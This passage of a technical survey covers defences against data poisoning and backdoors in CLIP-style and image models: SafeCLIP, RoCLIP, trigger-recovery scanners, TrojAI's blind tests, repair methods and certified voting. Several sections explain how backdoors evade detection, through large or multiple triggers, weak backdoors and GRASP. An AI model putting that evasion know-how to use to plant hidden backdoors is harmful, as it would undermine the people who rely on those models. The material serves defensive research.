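4. It trains on the safe pairs in the ordinary way, and keeps training on the risky images and captions separately. After every epoch, it scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

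The patched bus should start among the risky pairs because the first step has placed it with other buses, far from any banana caption.

The amount of training in the second step strongly affects how many poisoned pairs end up in the safe set. The share was 0.09% with one gentle epoch, 12.3% with none, and 6.8% with two.

On the full 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, the researchers poisoned 0.05% of the data for the patch and targeted attacks and 0.15% for three others. The safe set began with 17.8% of the pairs. SafeCLIP held all five attacks to 0.3% or less. It classified 18.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 19.4% for ordinary CLIP, and on average over ten test datasets it was 0.9 points better. RoCLIP stopped the same attacks but managed only 5.8% on ImageNet. Part of that gap may come from training time, because the researchers trained RoCLIP for 24 epochs and the others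 for 48. (Longer training lets more attacks through RoCLIP.)

SafeCLIP lengthened training by about 30%, and RoCLIP by about 6%.

### Results from another team

Huang and colleagues ran both methods on their 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. The table lists the attack success rates they measured alongside those SafeCLIP's developers reported.

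| Attack | Developers' test, ordinary CLIP → SafeCLIP | Huang and colleagues, ordinary CLIP | Huang and colleagues, RoCLIP | Huang and colleagues, SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% → 0% | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Clean-label patch | 58.3% → 0% | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 100% → 0.3% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% |
| Slight warp | 96% → 0% | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
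| Colour filter | Not tested | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% |
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% → 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both methods still stopped the patch, but neither reliably stopped the overlay or gave any protection against targeted poisoning. Higher poisoning rates can't explain the difference, because the second team used lower ones. The targeted result is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks, because Huang and colleagues used a single photograph as the target. Each 100% therefore means that one model misclassified one picture, whereas the developers' figures cover 16.

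The failures on the overlay and the colour filter are easier to explain. Huang and colleagues also measured how well SafeCLIP's sorting step separated poisoned pairs from clean ones. Its AUC was 83% for the patch but only 57% for the overlay and 46% for the colour filter, so for those two triggers the sorting was little or no better than chance.

It was no better for the clean-label patch, at 47%, since correct captions give the sorting little to detect. SafeCLIP had addressed this objection with a test on correctly captioned poisons, in which 94.5% of the patched images were in the risky set and no attack succeeded. But about 89% of all pairs in the million-pair dataset it used start in the risky set, so 94.5% is only a modest improvement on random sorting.

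Huang and colleagues also found RoCLIP less accurate than SafeCLIP on ImageNet. RoCLIP classified between 12% and 15% of pictures correctly, while SafeCLIP classified around 17%, about the same as ordinary CLIP. Li and colleagues found a far larger loss when they used RoCLIP against MM-Poison, an attack on image-text models. RoCLIP reduced the attack's success by 21 points and performance on clean data by 59 points. Their own filter, TraceGuard, reduced the attack's success by 20 points and clean performance by half a point.

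Robust training can also add to the protection from filtering. Huang and colleagues retrained CLIP on their filtered data with extra training on images and text separately, much as SafeCLIP does with its risky pairs. The attack with three triggers and several targets succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 15% after filtering and ordinary training. Accuracy also rose by about one percentage point.

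### OTCCLIP: matching regions to words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP compare one embedding of the whole image with one embedding of the whole caption. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that these embeddings capture the dominant subject but can miss small inconsistencies, so comparing them sometimes matches an image with the wrong caption. Their method, OTCCLIP, also gives each image a new caption from a random pool, but chooses it by comparing regions of the image with individual words.

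Optimal transport is a way of finding the cheapest plan for moving goods from a set of suppliers to a set of customers. Here the regions are the suppliers and the words are the customers. Let $s_{uv}$ be the similarity between region $u$ and word $v$, and let $T_{uv}$ be the amount that the plan moves from one to the other. Leaving out a term that speeds up the calculation, the cost of matching an image to a caption is

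$$M=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})$$

where every region must send, and every word must receive, a fixed amount.

Suppose a picture has two regions, a dog and a ball, and each sends half the total weight to the words in a caption. For the caption "dog, ball", the dog region has a similarity of 0.9 to "dog", the ball region has a similarity of 0.8 to "ball", and the other similarities are low. If distance is one minus similarity, the best plan has an average distance of $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.2=0.15$. For "banana, plate", if every similarity is 0.2, any plan has an average distance of 0.8. The software therefore chooses the first caption, even if an attacker supplied the second.

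Some wrong captions will still get through, so OTCCLIP adds training objectives that give more weight to image regions and caption words that match well, and others that use only the image or only the caption. Zhang and colleagues report that attack success fell to zero in most of their tests and that accuracy was better than with earlier defences. The matching takes more computation, since an image with 49 regions and a caption with 20 words require 980 comparisons where RoCLIP needs one.

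### Using CLIP to guide another model

CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense (CGD), by Xu and colleagues, protects ordinary classifiers trained on labelled data. It combines ABL's clue with the judgement of a public CLIP model. The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data, then gives each image $x$ with label $y$ two scores of the form

$$S=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a model assigns to the label. One score comes from CLIP. If CLIP gives a patched bus a 1% chance of being a banana, the score is 4.6, and a real banana at 90% scores 0.1. A high CLIP score therefore suggests a false label. The other score comes from the suspect classifier after five epochs, and an unusually low one suggests a trigger that the classifier learned quickly.

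CGD treats an image as poisoned if it is in the top 10% by CLIP's score or the bottom 10% by the classifier's. It treats an image as clean only if it is outside the top 20% by CLIP's score and outside the bottom 20% by the classifier's. It then continues training the classifier to label the clean images correctly, stop giving the suspected poisons their supplied labels, and move its predictions for those suspected poisons towards CLIP's.

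On CIFAR-10, CGD cut the average success rate of the same 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. CGD took less than three minutes after the initial training. Xu and colleagues also tested it against three attacks on each of 17 datasets. It failed completely against one attack on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, little better than guessing among ten digits.

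The CLIP model in these experiments was itself trained on LAION's data, which could have been poisoned, so Xu and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP models they had backdoored.

| Backdoor in CLIP, compared with the classifier's | Success of classifier's original trigger | Success of CLIP's trigger on the classifier | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different trigger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.8% |
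| Same trigger, different target | 0.0% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
| Same trigger, same target | 0.1% | 0.1% | 92.3% |

CGD removed the classifier's backdoor in every case and didn't pass CLIP's backdoor on to the classifier. The last case is the hardest because the backdoored CLIP model predicts the same false labels, so its predictions don't reveal the poison. The poison was detectable instead because the classifier learned the patch quickly.

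But this test used only a simple fixed patch, which ABL also handles well. Xu and colleagues don't report a test of CGD that combines a compromised CLIP model with the warping attack, which ABL mostly missed. That test would be harder, since both warning signs might fail at once.

### Accuracy on rare subjects

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP can treat a rare subject much like poison. Suppose ten captions in a million name a particular beetle. RoCLIP's pool holds 20,000 captions, so on average only 0.2 of them name the beetle. In most matching epochs, RoCLIP will pair the beetle's photograph with a caption about some other insect.

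With SafeCLIP, the same photograph will probably start in the risky set, because the epoch at a low learning rate connects only large groups of similar images and captions. The model can't learn to link the photograph to the name in its caption until the pair enters the safe set, and many pairs never do. The safe set starts at 17.8% of the data and grows by one percentage point in each of the 43 epochs after the warm-up, reaching about 61%.

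The developers reply that longer training uses more of the data. When they trained for 64 epochs on a million pairs, the safe set grew to 80% of the pairs and ImageNet accuracy rose from 9.9% to 12.6%, while both tested attacks still had a success rate of zero. This helps with uncommon subjects, but the 20% of pairs still outside the safe set may well include the rarest ones.

The published accuracy figures can't show whether adding a defence makes a model worse at fine distinctions, because the ordinary CLIP model had barely learned them. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, it identified only 3.3% of pictures from 37 pet breeds, where guessing would get 2.7%. For 100 types of aircraft it got 1.0%, the same as guessing.

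### Poisoning rates and dataset size

SafeCLIP's developers acknowledge that its sorting can't isolate most poisoned pairs when they make up 0.5% of the data. On a small dataset of 80,000 images, it still blocked a patch backdoor at that rate. Zhang and colleagues, who developed OTCCLIP, add that SafeCLIP puts over 70% of the clean data in the risky set at 0.5%. This is a weak objection, since SafeCLIP also starts with more than 80% in the risky set at far lower poisoning rates.

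A limit of 0.5% is generous for an attack on a web-scale dataset. In LAION-400M, it amounts to 2 million poisoned pictures, ten times as many as Carlini and colleagues could have controlled by spending $1,000. The limit matters more for a small dataset or a single specialised collection, where an attacker might supply one picture in 200.

The small size of the experiments is a bigger problem. SafeCLIP's largest test used 3 million pairs, and LAION-400M has more than 130 times as many. The developers argue that SafeCLIP will protect larger datasets because the poisoning rate in its initial safe set falls as the dataset grows. The rate fell from 0.0018% at 100,000 pairs to 0.0004% at a million, but rose to 0.0006% at 3 million.

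Even at a constant rate, more poisoned pairs would remain in a larger dataset. If 400 million pairs gave the same proportions as 3 million, the initial safe set would hold about 71 million pairs, including roughly 430 poisoned ones. Carlini and Terzis used fewer, 300, for their backdoor, though their dataset was much smaller.

SafeCLIP also needs many passes through the data, since its safe set grows by only one percentage point per epoch. A trainer with billions of pairs may make only a few passes, which would leave most captions unused. Enlarging the safe set faster would fix that, but the developers warn that it also raises the risk of admitting poisoned pairs.

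## Tests of whether a trained model contains a backdoor

Only the people who train a model can use data filtering and robust training. Someone who downloads a trained model can search it for a trigger, compare its weights with those of other models, try to repair it, or screen each image before the model processes it.

These methods all look for backdoors, so they could miss targeted poisoning.

### Neural Cleanse

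In 2019, Bolun Wang and others published Neural Cleanse, a test for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. It relies on the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Making a clean model mistake buses, dogs and kitchens for bananas normally requires altering a large part of each picture, but in a model with the checkerboard backdoor, altering a few pixels is enough.

The defender needs the model and some clean pictures. For each class $t$, software searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how much of the pattern replaces the original, so a picture $x$ becomes

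$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f(x'),t\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The first sum is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered pictures to class $t$. The second sum measures the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The search estimates the smallest patch that makes $f$ assign every picture to class $t$.

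Suppose a model has ten classes. The mask for "banana" has a size of 12, and the other nine have sizes of 85, 88, 92, 94, 96, 99, 101, 104 and 110. The median size is 95. The distances from that median, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 15 and 83, and their own median is 6.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 9.6. The anomaly score for "banana" is therefore

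$$\frac{95-12}{9.6}\approx 8.6$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its score is above 2. In this example, it flags "banana" and gives the defender a rough picture of the trigger.

### Triggers that escape the search

The same calculation can miss a backdoor. If the trigger covered much of the picture and its mask had a size of 80, "banana" would score only 1.6. If the attacker had planted small triggers for five of the ten classes, the median would fall so far that small masks no longer looked unusual. With mask sizes of 11 to 15 for those five classes and 96, 99, 101, 104 and 110 for the rest, no class would score above 1.

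Some triggers affect only one kind of picture, such as a patch that makes the model label buses as bananas but doesn't change how it labels dogs. A search for a pattern that works on every picture may miss these triggers. The defender can test each pair of original and target classes separately, but a model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 pairs.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Its text network has a vocabulary of about 49,000 word pieces, which can form roughly 120 trillion sequences of three. An attacker could choose any of these sequences as the target. A defender could run the search for the 1,000 ImageNet categories but would miss a backdoor aimed at a politician's name, for example.

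DECREE, a method from 2023, searches for a small patch that gives unrelated pictures similar embeddings, the effect Carlini and Terzis measured in their backdoored CLIP model. This search doesn't require guessing the target. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say DECREE works well on image networks but largely ignores triggers in text.

### TrojAI's blind tests

The largest trial of backdoor detectors is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results.

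The test team, led by the standards institute NIST, produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Around 7,700 of the models classified images or located objects in them. The others processed text, detected malware or controlled simulated agents. None of the test rounds used CLIP-type models.

For the early image rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street photographs and added coloured polygons as triggers. Some polygons worked on every class, others only on one class, in one position or in one colour. Another trigger type tinted the whole picture like an Instagram filter. The testers also added polygons to some pictures without changing their labels, so that a model had to learn the exact condition for the attack.

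Research teams developed their detectors on a public set of models, then submitted them as self-contained programs. NIST ran the programs without internet access on models the teams had never seen. The first round had 1,000 public models and 200 withheld ones.

The table shows some of the results. The AUC now refers to whole models instead of images.

| Round | Task of the models | Detection method | AUC |
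|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Locating objects in images | Trigger recovery (ODSCAN) | 95.1% |
| 13 | Locating objects in images | Trigger recovery (ODSCAN) | 92.6% |
| 13 | Locating objects in images | Weight statistics | 75% |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | Weight statistics | 95% |
| 18 | Detecting malware | Weight statistics | 72% |
| 19 | Generating text | Recovery of the attacker's output (BAIT) | 100% |

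Detectors based on weight statistics examine a suspect model's weights without running it. They calculate figures such as the average and spread of each layer's weights, and a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models uses these figures to judge whether the model looks suspicious. This is fast and works well when the defender has many similar models. Someone checking a CLIP model would need a collection of clean and backdoored CLIP models, which would be very expensive to train from scratch.

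Trigger recovery was arguably the most successful approach, particularly for larger models, but it takes far more computation. In round 10, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours because they had to test every combination of original object, target class and position. ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by trying many possibilities briefly and continuing only with the promising ones. Across 594 models from the two object-detection rounds, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

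### Unfamiliar and weak backdoors

The teams in TrojAI received examples of each round's models and tuned their detectors to them. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to a round and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of training epochs. Adapting a detector from images to text took significant work even when the basic idea stayed the same. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

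The rounds also favoured strong backdoors. In round 19, for instance, NIST included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time. A backdoor created by poisoning web data may succeed much less often, as Carlini and Terzis's did.

Researchers in the programme later tested the detectors on models that NIST had left out because their backdoors were too weak. On the question-answering models, the median drop in AUC was less than five percentage points. In the text-generation round, four detectors that had scored 100% gave widely varying results on the weaker backdoors, and the worst did no better than chance. That second test had only 12 models, too few to estimate how often a detector with a perfect score would fail on weaker backdoors.

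An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade trigger recovery. Researchers in the programme developed GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. This makes the trigger harder to find with software that improves its guess step by step, but the backdoor still works.

A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference tested whether people could recognise recovered triggers. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet classifier and told entrants about 12 of them. They then showed the recovered triggers to 100 people, who picked what each one depicted from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

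For FEUD, the entry with the second-best average, people recognised 92% of the recovered images of a clownfish patch and 82% of those of a smiley patch, both of which worked on any picture. For two patches that worked on a single class, people recognised 45% and 17%. For four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of elephant skin, they recognised an average of 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. FEUD's developers had designed it mainly for patches.

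In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS conference, some entrants tried to tell clean image classifiers from backdoored ones, and others tried to build backdoored classifiers that detectors would miss. In 2023, the detection track moved to language models. Entrants received a model that they knew contained backdoors, along with the attacker's intended outputs, and had to find the triggers. This tests trigger recovery, but it can't measure how often a method would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

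### Testing CLIP's text network

Wang and colleagues developed AMDET, which checks CLIP-type models for backdoors triggered by a word or phrase. In one of their examples, adding "zzzz" to any caption makes the text network produce an embedding chosen by the attacker, such as the one for "cat".

The text network gives each word piece its own embedding and lets the pieces influence one another through a process called attention. In a clean model, most of the attention goes to a marker at the start of the text. In a backdoored model, it shifts to the trigger, which overrides the other words and makes their embeddings very similar. Wang and colleagues call this feature assimilation.

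AMDET looks for an artificial word that has this effect. Searching real words would mean trying a huge number of combinations, so the software adjusts an embedding $v$ directly, without requiring it to match any word. It inserts $v$ near the start of ordinary prompts and minimises

$$-\sum_{i,j}\cos(\hat x_i,\hat x_j)+\lambda\cos(x,\hat x)+\gamma\cos(\hat x,\hat x^{\,\text{ref}})$$

added up over the prompts. Here $\hat x_i$ is the embedding of word piece $i$ after $v$ is inserted, and $x$ and $\hat x$ are the embeddings of the whole prompt before and after. The last term compares $\hat x$ with the result from a reference model that the defender assumes is clean. The search therefore favours a $v$ that makes the words alike, changes the meaning of the prompt, and affects the suspect model differently from the reference.

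The researchers tested 3,600 models, half of which had backdoors with triggers one to 15 word pieces long. Each scan took five to six minutes on average on one graphics card. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision figures and assumes that the clean models were divided equally among the tests.

| Model type | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
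|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91–92% | about 13% |
| LongCLIP, which accepts longer texts | 95–98% | about 13% |
| SigLIP, trained with a different objective | 79–80% | 0% |

The overall F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 89.9%. AMDET did worse in another set of tests on CLIP, where it found 97% of the backdoored models but only 76% of its alarms were correct. If half of the models were clean, it flagged about 31% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their paper also gives two different values for $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, 0.1 and 1, so it isn't clear which settings produced which figures.

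AMDET still found at least 96% of the backdoored models when an adaptive attack penalised the model during training for making the word embeddings similar. With several triggers in the same model, it found about 80%.

AMDET's main weakness is that it depends on a reference model, without which it found none of the backdoors. Someone checking a fine-tuned copy of OpenAI's CLIP can use the original as the reference. If the original learned a backdoor from poisoned web data, there may be no clean earlier version to compare it with. AMDET also checks only the text network, so it wouldn't find the checkerboard patch. The defender would also need a method such as DECREE.

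In one approach from TrojAI, the defender trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then tests statistically for differences between the suspect and its students. This requires no separate clean model. Reese and colleagues describe it as one of the most successful methods when defenders have little data, because poisoned models differed noticeably from their students.

### When few models have backdoors

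About half of the models in the TrojAI and AMDET tests had backdoors. This gives researchers enough examples of both backdoored and clean models, but it makes an alarm look more reliable than it would be if backdoored models were rare.

For one type of attack on CLIP, for example, AMDET found 275 of 300 backdoored models and wrongly flagged about 40 of 300 clean ones, by the same calculation as before. The table applies these rates to 100,000 models.

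| Share with a backdoor | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,833 | 6,667 | 87% |
| 10% | 9,167 | 12,000 | 43% |
| 1% | 917 | 13,200 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 13,320 | 0.7% |

If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. A test can have this problem despite a high AUC, as with tests for rare poisons in a dataset.

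SigLIP raised no false alarms on about 600 clean models, which is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flags 0.5% of clean models would also raise none in about one such test in 20. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 were backdoored, roughly six out of seven alarms would be false.

A clean result is more useful. At the CLIP rates, a model that passes has about a tenth of its previous odds of containing a backdoor, but only for backdoors like those in the test.

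Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attack on widely used systems when applied to models from public repositories. They add that hidden triggers aren't currently being seen in the wild, but warn that this doesn't guarantee safety. These findings are some evidence that backdoors are rare, but the detectors can miss weak or unfamiliar ones.

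### Triggers that nobody planted

Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, or respond strongly to a pattern that nobody put in its training data, and trigger recovery can find both.

In TrojAI's object-detection rounds, software that searches for triggers could find patches that fooled clean models more than half the time. The triggers it recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because the reconstructions were imperfect. Since these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence about individual objects to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

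Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's original CLIP. To show the effect, they inserted an optimised embedding into various prompts for an image generator, which produced nearly the same picture whatever else the prompt contained. The embedding needn't match any word a person could type, so this doesn't show that an attacker could use it.

To separate such patterns from planted backdoors, AMDET moves $v$ slightly and measures how the loss changes. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is uneven around a natural pattern. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of its curvature measurements are positive, as they would be in a bowl. In one test, lowering this threshold to 60% caught every backdoor, but only 63% of the alarms were correct. Raising it to 90% made 78% of the alarms correct but missed about a tenth of the backdoors.

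A natural trigger that an attacker can exploit, as the birthday cake pattern might be, is as much of a problem for a user as a planted one. Whether somebody planted the trigger does matter for deciding whom to blame.

### Repairing a suspect model

Huang and colleagues point out that finding a trigger or detecting a backdoored model doesn't make the model safe. The user must still discard the model or remove the backdoor.

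Fine-pruning, from 2018, relies on the observation that a backdoor often uses neurons that are barely active on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons, and briefly trains the rest on clean data. An attacker who expects this can make the backdoor use neurons that the model also uses to classify clean images, so that removing them makes the model less accurate on those images.

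CleanCLIP, from 2023, retrains CLIP on image-caption pairs that are free of poison. It adds training objectives that bring the model's representation of each image closer to that of an altered copy, and does the same for each caption. This weakens the link between a trigger patch and a target word such as "banana". The defender needs clean pairs but doesn't need to know the trigger. Attackers have since developed backdoors that are harder to remove, including BadCLIP.

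Li and colleagues describe InverTune, published in 2026, as a method that first tries to recover the trigger, then retrains only selected parts of the model. This should damage the rest of the model less, but it depends on recovering a good enough trigger.

Repair can work well when the search for a trigger succeeds. FeatureRE, a trigger-recovery method from TrojAI, looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal representations as well as in the images. The FeatureRE paper reports that the method identified backdoored image classifiers with 93% accuracy and that repair reduced the attack success rate to 0.26% without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

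TrojAI's repair contests scored each entry by its fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{attack success before}-\text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 80% to 72% scores $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. The score falls if the backdoor remains or if the repair lowers accuracy.

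One of these contests used 21 language models, so its results are only indirect evidence about image models. NIST measured the language models' general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The table shows selected entries from late 2024.

| Entry | Attack success after repair | Exam score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 52% |
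| Lowest remaining attack success | 41% | 25% |
| Organisers' example program | 76% | 59% |

The entry that weakened the backdoors most left models that did no better than guessing. The highest-ranked entry preserved the models' ability, but the backdoors still worked about two-thirds of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be sure that no part of it remains. Repairing a clean model can also lower its accuracy without any benefit.

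### Screening pictures at run time

A user who keeps a suspect model can check each picture for a trigger before accepting the model's answer. STRIP, from 2019, blends the picture with several others and measures how much the model's answers vary. The model gives different answers when a clean picture of a bus is blended with a dog, a kitchen or a flower. If the picture contains a strong trigger for "banana", the model may answer "banana" every time.

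STRIP measures this variation as entropy. The entropy is 2 bits if the model gives four classes a probability of 25% each, and zero if it gives one class a probability of 100%. Unusually low average entropy suggests that the input contains a trigger.

The method relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. Blending the picture with another may erase a faint trigger, and a trigger that works only on buses may fail if the other picture obscures the bus. Screening also slows classification, since checking a picture with 100 blends means running the model 100 extra times.

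BDetCLIP compares a picture with text instead of other pictures. If CLIP classifies the picture as a banana, BDetCLIP measures its similarity to a detailed description of bananas and to an altered, largely irrelevant text. A clean picture of a banana should match the description much better. For a triggered picture, the two similarities tend to differ less because its embedding depends mostly on the trigger. An attacker who knows this could train the backdoor so that the gap for triggered pictures is closer to normal.

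Wang and colleagues object that methods of this kind depend on differences between clean and triggered inputs that defenders may not be able to observe in practice. Defenders have to decide how small a difference is suspicious, usually without confirmed triggers to test against. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean images would block 10,000 out of every million clean images.

Run-time screening can catch a trigger while someone is using it. The flagged image contains the attacker's actual pattern rather than a reconstruction, and a trainer who still has the training data can search it for that pattern.

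## What has been proved about detecting and resisting poison

Researchers have tested the detectors and training methods described so far only on known attacks. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including those not yet invented, but only if its assumptions hold. Some of the theorems below guarantee protection, while others show that it is impossible. They also assume different kinds of attackers, some of whom are unlike a stranger who changes images on the web.

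### A guarantee from voting

Levine and Feizi (2020) proved the best-known guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA). The defender splits the training pictures into $k$ parts and trains a separate classifier on each. The classifiers vote on every new picture, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Each poisoned picture goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

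A hash determines which part each picture goes into. Levine and Feizi add up the picture's pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder. The hash needn't be secret, because the guarantee already allows for an attacker who chooses which classifiers to corrupt. But it must depend only on the picture. If the software assigned pictures to parts in download order, one extra picture at the start would shift all the later ones and could change every part. Training also has to be repeatable, so the software sorts the pictures in each part and fixes the random numbers in advance.

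Suppose that $k$ is 100 and a picture of a bus gets 60 votes for "bus" and 40 for "banana". Each poison can move one vote from "bus" to "banana", which narrows the gap by two. Ten poisons produce a tie, and DPA gives ties to whichever class comes first in a fixed list. If "bus" comes first, the answer survives any ten poisons. If the list is alphabetical, "banana" wins the tie and the answer is safe against only nine. In general, the number of changes tolerated is

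$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-b}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, $b$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

A change here means adding or removing one training example. Swapping a picture does both, and the new picture may land in a different part from the old one, so each swap by a split-view attacker counts as two changes. The 60–40 vote is therefore safe against at most five swapped pictures.

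The defender can do this calculation without a clean dataset. If the votes come from classifiers trained on suspect data and $\rho$ is ten, then removing any ten examples would leave the answer unchanged. The answer may still be wrong, since 60 classifiers unaffected by poison can all be mistaken.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger doesn't fool classifiers trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). If clean classifiers vote 60–40 that a bus with a trigger patch is a bus, a handful of poisoned images can't change the result to "banana". The guarantee doesn't cover triggers that already fool the clean classifiers, as a tennis ball or birthday cake might.

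### What the guarantee costs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half the test pictures are still both correctly classified and provably safe.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
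| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough that a classifier trained on 20 of them is right about half the time, and 3,000 such classifiers are accurate when they vote together. CIFAR-10's photographs are harder. Splitting the training set into more parts allows larger voting margins in principle, but each classifier trains on fewer pictures and the votes are more divided. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 is wrong for more than half of the test pictures even without an attack.

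Nine changes is very few compared with the 500 poisons that the SAGE experiments planted in the same dataset. The comparison is a little unfair to DPA, because its figure holds for the worst nine changes anyone could make, and a real attacker may not find them. DPA was also less accurate, getting 70.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, while ordinary classifiers in the CGD experiments got about 92%.

Web-scale data makes the trade-off more extreme. Even a unanimous vote tolerates at most $k/2$ changes, and a 60–40 vote tolerates about $k/10$. The table shows how many parts a defender would need if typical votes split 60–40.

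| Attack to withstand | Size of dataset | Parts needed | Pairs for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 added pairs | 3 million | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 added pairs | 400 million | 3,000 | 133,000 |
| 300 added pairs | 5.85 billion | 3,000 | 1.95 million |
| 1,000 swapped pictures | 400 million | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 200,000 swapped pictures | 400 million | 4 million | 100 |

The third row shows that a larger dataset can help if an attack needs a fixed number of poisons, because it leaves more clean data for each model. But CLIP models trained on two or three million pairs classify fewer than 20% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so assuming a 60–40 vote among them is optimistic, and the user would have to run 3,000 networks on every picture. The last row uses the number of pictures in LAION-400M that Carlini and colleagues found an attacker could control for $1,000. Each model would then get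 100 pairs, too few to train a useful CLIP model.

Voting also requires a list of possible answers. It can protect zero-shot classification with a given set of categories, but the theorem does not apply to the many systems that use CLIP's embeddings directly.

Rare subjects are worst affected, as with RoCLIP, because most of the parts contain no example of them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the same objection more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that DPA works well only if everything worth learning appears in many examples, which isn't true of real datasets.

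### Stronger certificates

Several later papers improve on DPA. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version that cuts the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several classifiers, so that every classifier sees more data.

There may be little room for improvement beyond that. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. If that is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. Under the conjecture, if a learner needs a million pairs, a dataset of 400 million could tolerate only hundreds of poisoned pairs, whatever the voting scheme. Nobody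 has proved the conjecture in general.

The constant factor still matters in practice. DPA assumes that a single poison gives the attacker full control of a classifier, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) introduces EnsembleCert, which calculates how much poison each classifier can withstand before its vote changes. If each of the ten weakest "bus" voters could withstand two false labels, for example, the attacker would need 30 false labels instead of ten to change all ten votes. In the paper's tests, a few robust classifiers gave stronger guarantees than many weak ones. Using fewer classifiers could leave more training data for each, but the method applies only to very wide networks and to attackers who change labels.

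Split-view poisoning involves a different attacker, an outsider who can change the pictures but not the captions. The same limit applies to a second method in Levine and Feizi's paper, in which every classifier learns from all the pictures but is given labels only for its own part of the data. The method kept 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, for half of the test pictures, tolerated 392 false labels in the training data. These results depend on the assumption that all the training pictures are genuine.

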